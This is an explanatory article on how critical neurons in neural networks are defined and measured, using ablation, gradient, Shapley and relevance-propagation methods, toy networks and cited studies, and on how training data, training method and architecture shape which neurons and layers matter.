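# What decides which neurons matter in a neural network: training data, training method and depth

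## What is a critical neuron, and what does a fixed architecture leave open?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through many small computing elements. These elements are its neurons, or units, and they stand in layers: each layer takes in the numbers that the layer before it put out. Once training has finished, some neurons matter a great deal to a given decision and others hardly at all. A neuron is critical if switching it off, alone or along with a stated group, changes the decision or sharply lowers the network's performance. (The word has nothing to do with critical points and phase transitions in physics.)

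Two networks with exactly the same design can have different critical neurons, or different numbers of them. Separating what the design contains from what training adds helps explain how.

### Neurons, weights and architecture

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is called the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a layer whose inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 outputs 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6, or about 0.67. A second neuron, with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a sum of about −3.02 and outputs zero. The two activations differ only because the weights differ.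 Layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers.

In convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, "neuron" usually means a filter, a small set of weights that slides across the picture and produces a map of values. Some researchers call this a channel and keep "neuron" for one position in the map, but Feucht and Bau note that the papers they survey mostly count a filter as one neuron.

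A network's architecture specifies the types of layer, their sizes and the connections between them, but not the weights. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), a fixed architecture maps each choice of parameters θ to a function f<sub>θ</sub> from inputs to outputs. The parameters are the weights and the biases, which are constants that neurons add to their sums. An architecture therefore defines a very large family of functions, and training selects one of them.

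Training begins with random weights. The training program runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The examples are the training data. According to MIT's *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks*, the weights capture information from them for use on new data. The training procedure includes the error measure, the size and schedule of the steps, and any penalty on large weights. Training also uses a seed, a number from which the computer generates the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

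An experiment in *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that architecture alone does not determine what a network becomes. It trains a network with ten hidden layers of 256 neurons to sort small pictures of clothing into ten classes, and varies only the scale of the random starting weights. With very small weights, accuracy was still 10% after ten passes through the data, no better than guessing. Two standard scalings brought it to 84% and 87%. Repeats in other software gave 81–85% and 85–86%, so the gap between the standard scalings is small. At the very small scale, each layer multiplies the mean square of the training signal by 0.0128, so after nine layers only about 10<sup>−17</sup> of it remains, too little to move the early weights. The experiment measured accuracy and did not examine single neurons.

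### Switching neurons off

Ablation is the standard way to find out whether a neuron matters. The researcher sets only that neuron's output to zero and runs the network again. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier in which removing a single unit that responds to snow reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. But *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that most single neurons have little impact on accuracy, and that neurons that respond clearly to one class are no more likely to be important than neurons that don't.

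*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation removes a neuron from a network that was trained with that neuron present. A large drop in performance shows that this particular set of weights depends on the neuron. It doesn't show that the task requires such a neuron, since a network trained without it might have learned another way to do the task.

"Critical" has more than one definition in the literature. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) uses the term for the set of neurons in a layer that holds the most information about a prediction. This is a statistical property and doesn't involve switching neurons off. Other methods score influence differently, so the counts of critical neurons in two papers may refer to different things.

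### One architecture, four networks

A network small enough to check by hand shows what a fixed architecture leaves open. It has two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and one hidden layer of two units:

h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub>), h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>2</sub>)

The output is v<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub>, and the decision is "yes" when the output is above 0.4. On the input (1, 1), both hidden units have an activation of 1. We vary only the two output weights.

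| Output weights (v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>) | Intact | Without unit 1 | Without unit 2 | Critical alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0, yes | 0, no | 1.0, yes | unit 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0, yes | 1.0, yes | 0, no | unit 2 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6, yes | 0.3, no | 0.3, no | each unit |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0, yes | 0.5, yes | 0.5, yes | neither |

The four networks in the table have the same architecture and give the same decision on this input, but the number of units that are critical alone ranges from zero to two. In the (0.5, 0.5) network, the two units are critical only as a pair, and removing both reduces the output to zero. On this input, a unit is critical alone when v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub> is above 0.4 and the other unit's weight is 0.4 or less.

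Ablating unit 2 leaves the decision unchanged in both the (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) networks, but for different reasons. In the first, unit 2 contributes nothing. In the second, it contributes as much as unit 1, but unit 1 is enough to produce the same decision alone. Removing one neuron at a time and checking only the decision therefore cannot distinguish a redundant neuron from an idle one. Philosophers of causation call this problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by the one-at-a-time test neither rock broke it.

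Removing one unit from the (0.5, 0.5) network cuts the output from 1.0 to 0.5, so anyone who measures the output, and not just the decision, will notice the loss. Mueller writes that effects in real networks are generally additive in this way, and that he knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model where parts fully mask one another. But researchers often treat any effect below a chosen cut-off as unimportant, so they can still miss units that contribute to the output.

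The obvious remedy is to test groups of neurons, but there are many groups to test. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and a layer of 256 has 2<sup>256</sup>. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured all 4,096 subsets for groups of twelve neurons in small language models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and the right answer is Scar. Yavuz overwrote the twelve neurons' activations, a method related to ablation, with those from a question that asked only who the main character is. The answer changed to Simba. The whole group was rarely necessary. In one model of 1.7 billion parameters, four of the twelve neurons were enough for that question. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer to 3 of 10 questions in that model, and to 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 in two others.

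Such alternatives seemed to be more common when the model was close to changing its answer. Non-overlapping subsets that each sufficed existed for 13 of 15 close decisions, against 4 of 13 confident ones. These figures are best treated as illustrative, because the study is a single-author pilot and Yavuz chose the line between close and confident after seeing some of the data. In the toy network, the same dependence follows from arithmetic. The (0.3, 0.3) network is only 0.2 above the threshold, so removing either unit flips it. The (0.5, 0.5) network is 0.6 above, so flipping it requires removing both. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 makes each unit of the (0.5, 0.5) network critical alone, without changing any weight.

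### Why "neuron 17" has no counterpart in another run

Suppose we swap the hidden units of the (1, 0) network, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. Unit 1 now computes ReLU(x<sub>2</sub>) and has output weight 0, and unit 2 computes ReLU(x<sub>1</sub>) and has output weight 1. The output is still ReLU(x<sub>1</sub>) for every input, but unit 2 is now the critical one.

This is permutation symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes it out for a hidden layer of any width N. Let neuron j have incoming weights w<sub>j</sub>, bias b<sub>j</sub> and outgoing weights a<sub>j</sub>, let σ be the fixed function, and let π be any reordering of the neurons. Then

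Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>π(j)</sub> σ(w<sub>π(j)</sub> · x + b<sub>π(j)</sub>) = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> σ(w<sub>j</sub> · x + b<sub>j</sub>)

The two sides are the same sum with its terms in a different order. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) extends the point to any number of layers and to the channels of convolutional networks. The input and output neurons keep their places because each pixel or class label has a fixed meaning. Hidden neurons "have no inherent ordering" (*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, 2023). A hidden layer of 256 neurons can be arranged in 256! ways, a number with more than 500 digits, without changing the network's function.

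In a fully connected network, swapping any two neurons in a hidden layer leaves the training objective unchanged, as *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) notes. Any role that neuron 17 takes on could therefore have gone to neuron 18, and the random starting weights determine which one gets it. If every neuron in a layer started with the same weights, they would all receive the same correction at every step, and a layer of 256 would behave as though it had one neuron. *Dive into Deep Learning* checks this on a layer of 16 neurons, where the corrections were identical across neurons with constant starting weights and differed with random ones.

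If neuron 17 is critical in one run and idle in the next, that alone means very little, because neuron 203 may perform the same function in the second run.

A related symmetry makes the sizes of weights and activations a poor guide to a neuron's importance. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times as large but leaves the network's function unchanged. Setting that neuron to zero has the same effect on the network's output before and after this rescaling.

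### Number, location and identity

The statement that "the critical neurons changed" can therefore make three different claims, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The claim may be about how many neurons in a layer are critical, or what share of them. Relabelling neurons doesn't change a count, so researchers can compare counts across any two networks without matching up their neurons. They can also compare which layers contain the critical neurons, because permutation symmetry only reorders neurons within a layer. It is harder to compare which particular neurons are critical. Researchers need either a way to match neurons across networks, such as comparing their activations on the same inputs, or networks that share their starting weights, so that neuron 17 began as the same neuron in both. Shared starting weights make it meaningful to compare neurons by index, but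 a role may still have moved to a different neuron during training.

Comparing critical neurons by index number can mistake a change of labels for a real difference. The toy (1, 0) and (0, 1) networks have the same number of critical units (one) in the same location (the only hidden layer), but the units differ in identity. This difference is real because on the input (1, 0), one network outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. The (1, 0) network and its swapped copy also have critical units with different index numbers, but only the labels differ. A researcher who compared index numbers would report the same change in both cases. In larger networks, a researcher who compared only number and location could make the reverse error and miss a real difference, since two networks might each have twenty critical neurons in the same layer but, after careful matching, none in common.

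### Training data and test data

Data enter twice, first by shaping the weights and later by supplying the inputs on which somebody tests for critical neurons.

If the toy network's training data contain only examples of (1, 1) with the target 1 and (0, 0) with the target 0, the output weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit perfectly. The training procedure or the seed then determines whether the network depends on unit 1, depends on unit 2, or has no unit that is critical alone. A common penalty in training, on the sum of squared weights, would favour (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is 0.5 instead of 1. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* derives a more general tendency for permutation symmetry to pull neurons towards becoming copies of one another. If the data also include (1, 0) with the target 1 and (0, 1) with the target 0, only the weights (1, 0) still fit, and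 unit 1 is critical.

The example holds the weights into the hidden units fixed, but real training changes those too. The added examples then ensure that the decision depends on some unit that responds to x<sub>1</sub>, but the starting weights determine which unit.

Vu and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional architecture, to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. One copy started from random weights, and the other from the weights of a network already trained to recognize the ten digits. The two copies gave much the same outputs, and standard explanations of which pixels mattered were also similar. But the activations in the last layer differed, forming more distinct clusters, one for each digit, in the copy with the earlier training. This shows that networks with the same architecture and final task can give nearly the same answers while working differently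 internally. The comparison measured the pattern of activity across a layer, so it does not establish which single neurons are critical in either network. It also changed the starting weights and the training history together, so it cannot separate their effects.

The test data affect which units are critical even when the weights stay the same. In the (0.5, 0.5) network, removing either unit alone does not change the decision on the input (1, 1), so both units look dispensable if that is the only test input. On (1, 0), the output of 0.5 comes entirely from unit 1, and removing that unit changes the decision to "no". The same is true of unit 2 on (0, 1). On an even mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), removing either unit therefore changes half of the decisions.

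The snow unit is another example, since removing it would barely change an accuracy figure averaged over many classes with no snow in them. In Inception-v3, another image classifier, Vu and colleagues found a neuron that was active for pictures of single goldfish and silent for pictures of shoals, or the reverse. A test set with only one kind of picture would not reveal that difference. Mueller recommends diverse inputs for this reason. He imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, which could have nearly the same effect on questions about countries and differ only on a wider range of inputs. A study that trains one network on photographs and another on sketches, then tests each on its own kind of picture, therefore changes both the training data and the test data. It can attribute a difference in critical neurons to the training data only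 if it tests both networks on the same pictures.

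## How is a neuron's influence on a decision measured?

In the toy network, ablation meant setting an activation to zero. Researchers also replace activations with other values, or use scores that don't require ablation. Below, f(x) is the output score of interest for an input x, such as an image classifier's score for "dog", and a<sub>j</sub> is the activation of neuron j on that input.

### Ablation: zero, mean and resampling

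Every form of ablation replaces a<sub>j</sub> with another value. The neuron's effect is the resulting change in the output:

effect of neuron j = f(x) − f(x with a<sub>j</sub> replaced)

To measure the effect over a whole test set, researchers use accuracy or average error in place of f(x). In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compare four replacements for a neuron's activation. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a data set. Resampling uses the neuron's activation on another input. Peak ablation, which they propose, uses the neuron's most common value.

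Suppose a neuron's average activation is 4 and its activation on the current input is 5. Zero ablation lowers that activation by 5, and mean ablation lowers it by 1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference by splitting an activation into an average μ and a deviation δ(x) that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only δ(x). Mean ablation therefore shows no effect for a neuron that outputs 4 on every input, even if later layers rely on that constant.

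Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablation does damage in two ways. It removes the information the neuron carried, and it can give later layers a value unlike those they usually receive. To see how much the replacement value matters, they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in several models. Attention neurons are elements of the vectors computed inside attention layers, which combine information from different words or image patches. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in percent, for two language models (OPT and Mistral) and an image classifier (ViT).

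| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| Resampling (random tokens or pixels) | 27.5 | 26.1 | 39.3 |

Removing the same half of Mistral's neurons lowers accuracy by 12 points under zero ablation and by 34 under resampling. Which method does more damage can also depend on how many neurons are removed. In RoBERTa, another language model, peak ablation did less damage than zero ablation when half the neurons were removed, but more when 90% were.

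Zero and mean ablation often agree on components that researchers have already identified as important. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ablated groups of neurons selected for particular tasks in language models, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.80 to 0.98. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads, which are much larger than neurons, from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on school mathematics problems fell by about 41 points with zero ablation and 36 with mean ablation. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the same component first out of 24 with zero, mean and swapped activations.

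The comparison with random neurons can depend on the ablation method. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to a grammatical contrast in seven language models. Their units are elements of the vectors that pass between layers. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units. With mean ablation, the figures were 7.88% and 5.82%. The damage from the selected units hardly changed, but their advantage over random ones shrank by about two thirds, so mean ablation alone would have given much weaker evidence that the selected units were special. The correlation between the two methods ranged from 0.54 in one model to 0.999 in another.

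### Activation, gradient and the Shapley value

Ablating every neuron separately takes one run of the network per neuron and input. The alternative that takes the least compute is the size of the activation, |a<sub>j</sub>|. *NEAT* (2025) lists several scores for neurons in language models, including this one, the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector, ‖v<sub>j</sub>‖, and the product |a<sub>j</sub>|·‖v<sub>j</sub>‖. The rescaling of ReLU neurons described earlier changes the activation but not the product. However, neither the activation nor the product reflects how later layers use the neuron's output.

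The gradient ∂f/∂a<sub>j</sub> does. It is the rate at which the output changes when a<sub>j</sub> changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, multiply it by the activation to estimate the effect of zero ablation:

|f(x) − f(x with a<sub>j</sub> = 0)| ≈ |a<sub>j</sub> · ∂f/∂a<sub>j</sub>|

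The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the activation falls to zero. Suppose the output is a<sub>j</sub> capped at 1, and a<sub>j</sub> is 3. A small change in a<sub>j</sub> doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the score are both zero, even though setting a<sub>j</sub> to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient while the layer's activations a grow from zero to their actual values:

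c<sub>j</sub> = a<sub>j</sub> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂f(αa)/∂a<sub>j</sub> dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from zero. In the capped example, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the correct effect. Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. A neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible group of other neurons in its layer. With N neurons in the layer, and f(C) for the output when only the neurons in group C are active, it is

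φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>C</sub> [ |C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N! ] · ( f(C ∪ {j}) − f(C) )

where the sum runs over all groups C that don't contain j. The factor in square brackets is the probability that exactly the neurons in C come before j when all N join in random order.

In the (0.5, 0.5) toy network with input (1, 1), unit 1 changes the decision from "no" to "yes" if it joins first. If it joins second, the decision is already "yes". With "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, its Shapley value is the average of the two changes, ½, although ablating it alone has no effect. In the (0.3, 0.3) network with the same input, unit 1 changes the decision only if it joins second, so its value is again ½, although ablating it alone does change the decision. The Shapley value thus detects units that can replace each other, but it gives them the same score as units that are both needed.

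A neuron's influence can rarely be calculated exactly, because in a layer of 256 neurons the calculation for each one covers 2<sup>255</sup> groups of the others. Khakzar and colleagues therefore approximate it with integrated gradients.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and the threshold rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then divides each of their shares among the neurons of the layer before that, until it reaches the input. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the basic rule. If w<sub>ik</sub> is the weight from neuron i to neuron k in the next layer, and R<sub>k</sub> is the relevance of neuron k, then

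R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> ( a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ik</sub> / Σ<sub>h</sub> a<sub>h</sub>w<sub>hk</sub> ) · R<sub>k</sub>

Suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 1 feed the output with weights 3 and 4. They supply 6 and 4 of the output score of 10, and these amounts are their relevances. The first neuron then divides its 6 among the neurons that feed it. A neuron that supplied a third of the first neuron's input receives 2 from it, plus any relevance from other neurons. Since every neuron passes on all the relevance it received, the relevances in each layer sum to the output score, f(x). A negative relevance means that the neuron counted against the class.

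If the output is a plain weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, several measures give neuron i in that layer the same score, its activation times its output weight (a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>). This is the relevance LRP assigns, the amount by which zero ablation lowers the output, the activation times gradient, and the Shapley value of the output. In earlier layers, the neurons' effects pass through more ReLUs, so the measures can differ. In VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, Khakzar and colleagues found that the neurons selected by activation times gradient and by integrated gradients overlapped more towards the final layers.

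Relevances are continuous, so counting critical neurons requires a cut-off. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) sorts the neurons in each layer by relevance and selects those with the highest positive relevances until the selected relevances sum to more than a fraction α of the output score. For example, if a layer's relevances sum to an output score of 10 and α is 0.7, the selected relevances must sum to more than 7.

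- With relevances (5, 3, 1.5, 0.5), the first neuron gives 5 and the first two give 8. The rule selects two neurons of four, a critical share of 50%.
- With relevances (3, 2.5, 2.5, 2), the first two neurons give 5.5 and the first three give 8. The rule selects three neurons of four, a critical share of 75%.

Both layers account for the same output, but the second spreads it more evenly. The critical share therefore measures how evenly relevance is distributed, and a larger share doesn't mean that the layer matters more. Negative relevances also affect the share. The relevances (8, 5, −1, −2) also sum to 10, but the first neuron's relevance alone exceeds 7. A critical share can therefore fall because more neurons count against the decision.

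Xie and colleagues average the critical share over layers and call the result the width. The width depends strongly on α. In a five-layer classifier of handwritten digits, it was 9.3% at α = 0.7 and 33.3% at α = 1, with the same weights and images.

To check that the selected neurons matter, Xie and colleagues set them to zero, which they call masking, and count how many predictions change. The inconsistency rate is

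(number of inputs whose predicted class changes after masking) / (number of inputs)

The share of predictions that change can be measured without correct labels, and it counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one. For the digit classifier at α = 0.8, masking the critical neurons changed 95.8% of predictions, and masking all the others changed 1.9%. In a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the rates at α = 0.7 were 100% and 0%. Guessing at random among ten classes would change about 90% of predictions. The rate reaches 100% because the method chooses, for each picture separately, the neurons that support the predicted class, so masking them pushes the decision towards other classes.

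The selected set may contain more neurons than are needed to change a prediction. Xie and colleagues also grouped pictures with similar critical neurons and kept only the neurons that were critical for more than 90% of a group. In the CIFAR-10 network, these shared lists contained 5.4% of neurons, compared with 20.9% for the individual lists, and masking the shared neurons still changed 98.2% of predictions.

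Not all variants of LRP are suitable for studying the effects of training, because a score must depend on the network's weights to show what training changed. Khakzar and colleagues cite earlier work which found that one variant, LRP-α1β0, produces the same map of important pixels even after the weights have been randomised. (The α in its name is unrelated to the threshold.)

### Resetting a whole layer

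The remaining measures apply to whole layers rather than single neurons. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) train a network and then reset the weights of one layer d. In re-initialisation, they restore the layer's starting weights θ<sub>d</sub><sup>0</sup>. In re-randomisation, they draw new weights from the distribution that produced the starting weights. In both cases, they keep the other layers' trained weights and do not train the network further. The layer is critical if the test error rises sharply and ambient, or auxiliary, if it barely rises. Zhang and colleagues set no universal threshold because they found the contrast between the two kinds of layer obvious.

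The two resets can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a layer matters. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons trained on handwritten digits, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while re-initialising did serious harm only when applied to the first layer. The later layers didn't need their learned weights, but they couldn't work with just any random weights. One plausible reason is that the rest of the network had adapted during training to these layers' starting weights.

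Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, also randomise one layer at a time, but they compare all the output probabilities. If p is the list of class probabilities before the reset and q the list after it, the cosine distance is

1 − (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

and a layer's criticality is the average distance over all test images. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the network gives the classes cat, dog and fox the probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). After the reset it gives them (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Accuracy doesn't change, since both answers are wrong, but the cosine distance is about 0.74. The measure also registers a loss of confidence that leaves the answer the same. It therefore tends to find more layers critical than lost accuracy would.

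Randomisation makes the results vary by chance. The standard error reached 45% for a few layers in some models, so Gavrikov and colleagues averaged three trials, each on the same kind of sample of 10,000 images. They also reset individual layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues reset blocks of several layers in the larger networks, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### How far the measures disagree

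A common shortcut in pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller, is to treat large weights as important. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 pictures in 100 classes. They use the word "neuron" for a single weight, so their results concern individual connections and not whole neurons. They ranked all the weights by size, then ranked them again by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. If S<sub>w</sub> is the top 10% by size and S<sub>a</sub> is the top 10% by lost accuracy, the overlap is

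|S<sub>a</sub> ∩ S<sub>w</sub>| / |S<sub>w</sub>|

The highest overlap between the rankings was only about 25%, compared with about 10% for two unrelated rankings. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than the measurement noise, which makes the ranking by lost accuracy unreliable for large networks. They trust it most for LeNet, their smallest network. Noise pushes the overlap towards 10% even if large weights are important, so the low overlap is partly a result of the method.

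Separately, the paper's formula for lower intervals of the ranking can give values above 1, despite the limit of 1 stated in the paper. When two rankings place the same two weights in opposite orders, the formula gives 0 for the first interval and 2 for the second. This does not affect the figure for the top 10%.

In other tests in the same study, large weights appeared much more important. Adding a small constant to the largest 10% of weights in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. When Chen and colleagues removed the largest 10% and retrained the rest, accuracy did not recover. Most of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The study gives no estimates of variation between runs, and removing a tenth of all weights also reduces what the network can learn. Still, weights that seem fairly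 ordinary when removed one at a time can seem indispensable when removed together.

Results differ more fundamentally among methods that search for a "critical pathway", a small part of the network that produces a given answer. One approach looks for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the output. Khakzar and colleagues show that this can select neurons that had nothing to do with the original answer. Removing an active neuron switches on any neuron it was suppressing, and the search may then keep the newly active one. They wrote an algorithm that exploits this and ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 photographs. Of the 10% of neurons that it kept, about 69% had been inactive in the intact network. An existing method also selected such neurons, which made up about 8% of its selection with its best settings and more with random ones.

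Khakzar and colleagues selected neurons by their contribution, using activation times gradient or integrated gradients. Both scores are zero for an inactive neuron by definition, so the fact that neither method selects inactive neurons doesn't prove that the chosen neurons are the right ones. As a further check, they generated images that strongly activated each pathway for a photograph of figs. The images for pathways selected by contribution showed recognisable figs, while most of those for pathways selected by pruning looked like noise.

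For language models, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared scores by testing whether the neurons they selected affected predictions. Every score that used a gradient did better than the three that used only activations. But which score does best also depends on the form of ablation in the test. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well when activations were swapped between inputs did much worse when activations were set to zero.

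Vu and colleagues define critical neurons by the information these neurons hold about a prediction. They found that some critical neurons had low average activation and were not among the most active for their class. Methods that score contributions usually missed these neurons.

A neuron's measured influence also depends on which output is used to measure it. Language models that reason step by step usually write the answer in their reasoning before they state it formally. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that the final answer is then so easy to predict that removing one attention head hardly affects it. Mishra removed the lowest-scoring heads from two models of 1.5 billion parameters. With the same number of heads removed, accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 points lower when the scores came from the final answer than when they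 came from the reasoning.

### Why a single ablation can miss an important neuron

The toy (0.5, 0.5) network had two units that could replace each other, and Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network seems to contain the same kind of redundancy on a larger scale. They divided each picture's critical neurons into fifths by relevance and masked one fifth at a time. Masking the most relevant fifth changed only 9.13% of predictions, and masking the others changed 7.65%, 3.29%, 2.39% and 0.58%. These add up to about 23%, but masking all five together changed 100%. Xie and colleagues conclude that all the critical neurons matter in this network. Since the network keeps most of its answers after losing any one fifth, the remaining neurons must usually be able to compensate. In AlexNet, however, trained on photographs of house numbers, masking the most relevant fifth alone changed 99.96% of predictions.

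Testing layers one at a time can also understate their combined influence. Zhang and colleagues found many layers in ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, that they could reset individually with little effect, but resetting all of them together did serious damage.

A network can also compensate through a neuron that was inactive before the ablation. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1, and neuron B in the next layer computes ReLU(1 − 2A). A skip connection carries A past B's layer, and the output is A + B. While A is active, B is zero and the output is 1. If we set A to zero, B becomes 1 and the output is still 1. A therefore has no effect under zero ablation, but activation times gradient gives it a score of 1 because A produced the whole output on this input. The scores differ because activation times gradient reflects how the intact network reached its answer, while zero ablation reflects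 what would happen without A.

The remedy is again to ablate neurons in groups. Adding up their individual relevance scores is not enough, because when neurons interact, the sum can differ widely from the effect of removing the whole group. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) treats the two as separate measures.

Mishra measured that difference in a language model with 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. Ablating one neuron changed the model's error on its reasoning by a median of 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that Mishra estimated as the smallest measurable effect. Rankings from two halves of the data correlated at 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. Ablating a whole group of 100 increased the error for 90% of the groups, but the sum of the individual effects was negative in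 every group.

Mishra interprets this as cancellation between neurons, not just redundancy. The evidence for cancellation is weaker than the evidence that single-neuron rankings are unreliable. If a hundred effects are each too small to measure, their sum may be mostly measurement error, and a slight bias in the calculations could make it negative every time.

### Holding the measure constant

If one study reports that 10% of a network's neurons are critical and another reports 30% for the same architecture trained differently, almost all of the difference could come from α. In Xie and colleagues' digit classifier, changing only α moves the share across nearly that whole range. In most of their later experiments, they chose α separately for each network, between 0.7 and 0.9. That is reasonable for finding the neurons that best explain each network's decisions, but the resulting shares can't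 be compared between networks. Xie and colleagues also report that VGG16's critical neurons differ between data sets, but the number of critical neurons can be meaningfully compared only at the same α.

Using the same procedure on both networks doesn't always make them comparable. Mean ablation requires choosing a data set to average over. If one network was trained on photographs and the other on sketches, averaging over each network's own training pictures gives the two networks different replacement values. If photographs are used for both, the second network's values come from pictures it wasn't trained on. Zero ablation avoids this choice, but zero is an ordinary activation for a ReLU neuron and can be an unusual one for a neuron of another type. A researcher can repeat the comparison with both mean and zero ablation to see whether the difference between the networks remains.

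If two networks start from different accuracies, the same drop in percentage points doesn't mean that the ablated neurons were equally important to both. A 20-point drop from 90% to 70% leaves a network fairly reliable, but a drop from 30% to 10% leaves a ten-class network guessing.

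## What do the architecture and the number of layers settle by themselves?

Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence that a network's architecture determines where its important parts lie. They reset one layer at a time in image classifiers from three families. In two families the critical layers were near the input, and in the third they were spread throughout the network. A critical layer must contain neurons whose learned weights the network needs, but resetting the layer doesn't show how many or which ones.

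### Where the critical layers lie

In a fully connected network, each layer feeds only the next one. The network for handwritten digits described earlier had one critical layer, next to the input. VGG networks also connect their layers in sequence, with convolutional layers first and fully connected ones at the end. On CIFAR-10 they had more critical layers, but these were also near the input, and resetting the later layers did little harm.

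In ResNets, by contrast, the critical blocks were spread throughout the network, often at the start of a stage. A ResNet has a short opening stage and then usually four main stages, each a row of similar blocks of two or three convolutional layers. From one main stage to the next, the maps of values halve in height and width and the number of channels doubles. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each stage as a small network, with its most sensitive part near its input.

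The likely reason is the way the blocks connect. A residual block computes some function f of its input x and passes on

y = x + f(x)

In most blocks, a skip connection carries the input x unchanged and adds it to the block's computed result, f(x), to give the output y. If f(x) is small compared with x, replacing it with the output of untrained weights changes y very little. The first block of a stage produces an output with a different shape from x, so its skip connection has to transform x too, and resetting the block leaves no unchanged copy of x.

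Re-randomisation supports this explanation. No layer of the digit network tolerated new random weights, but in the ResNets, every residual block that tolerated its own starting weights also tolerated new random ones. The final layer of a ResNet, which has no skip connection, tolerated its starting weights but not new random ones.

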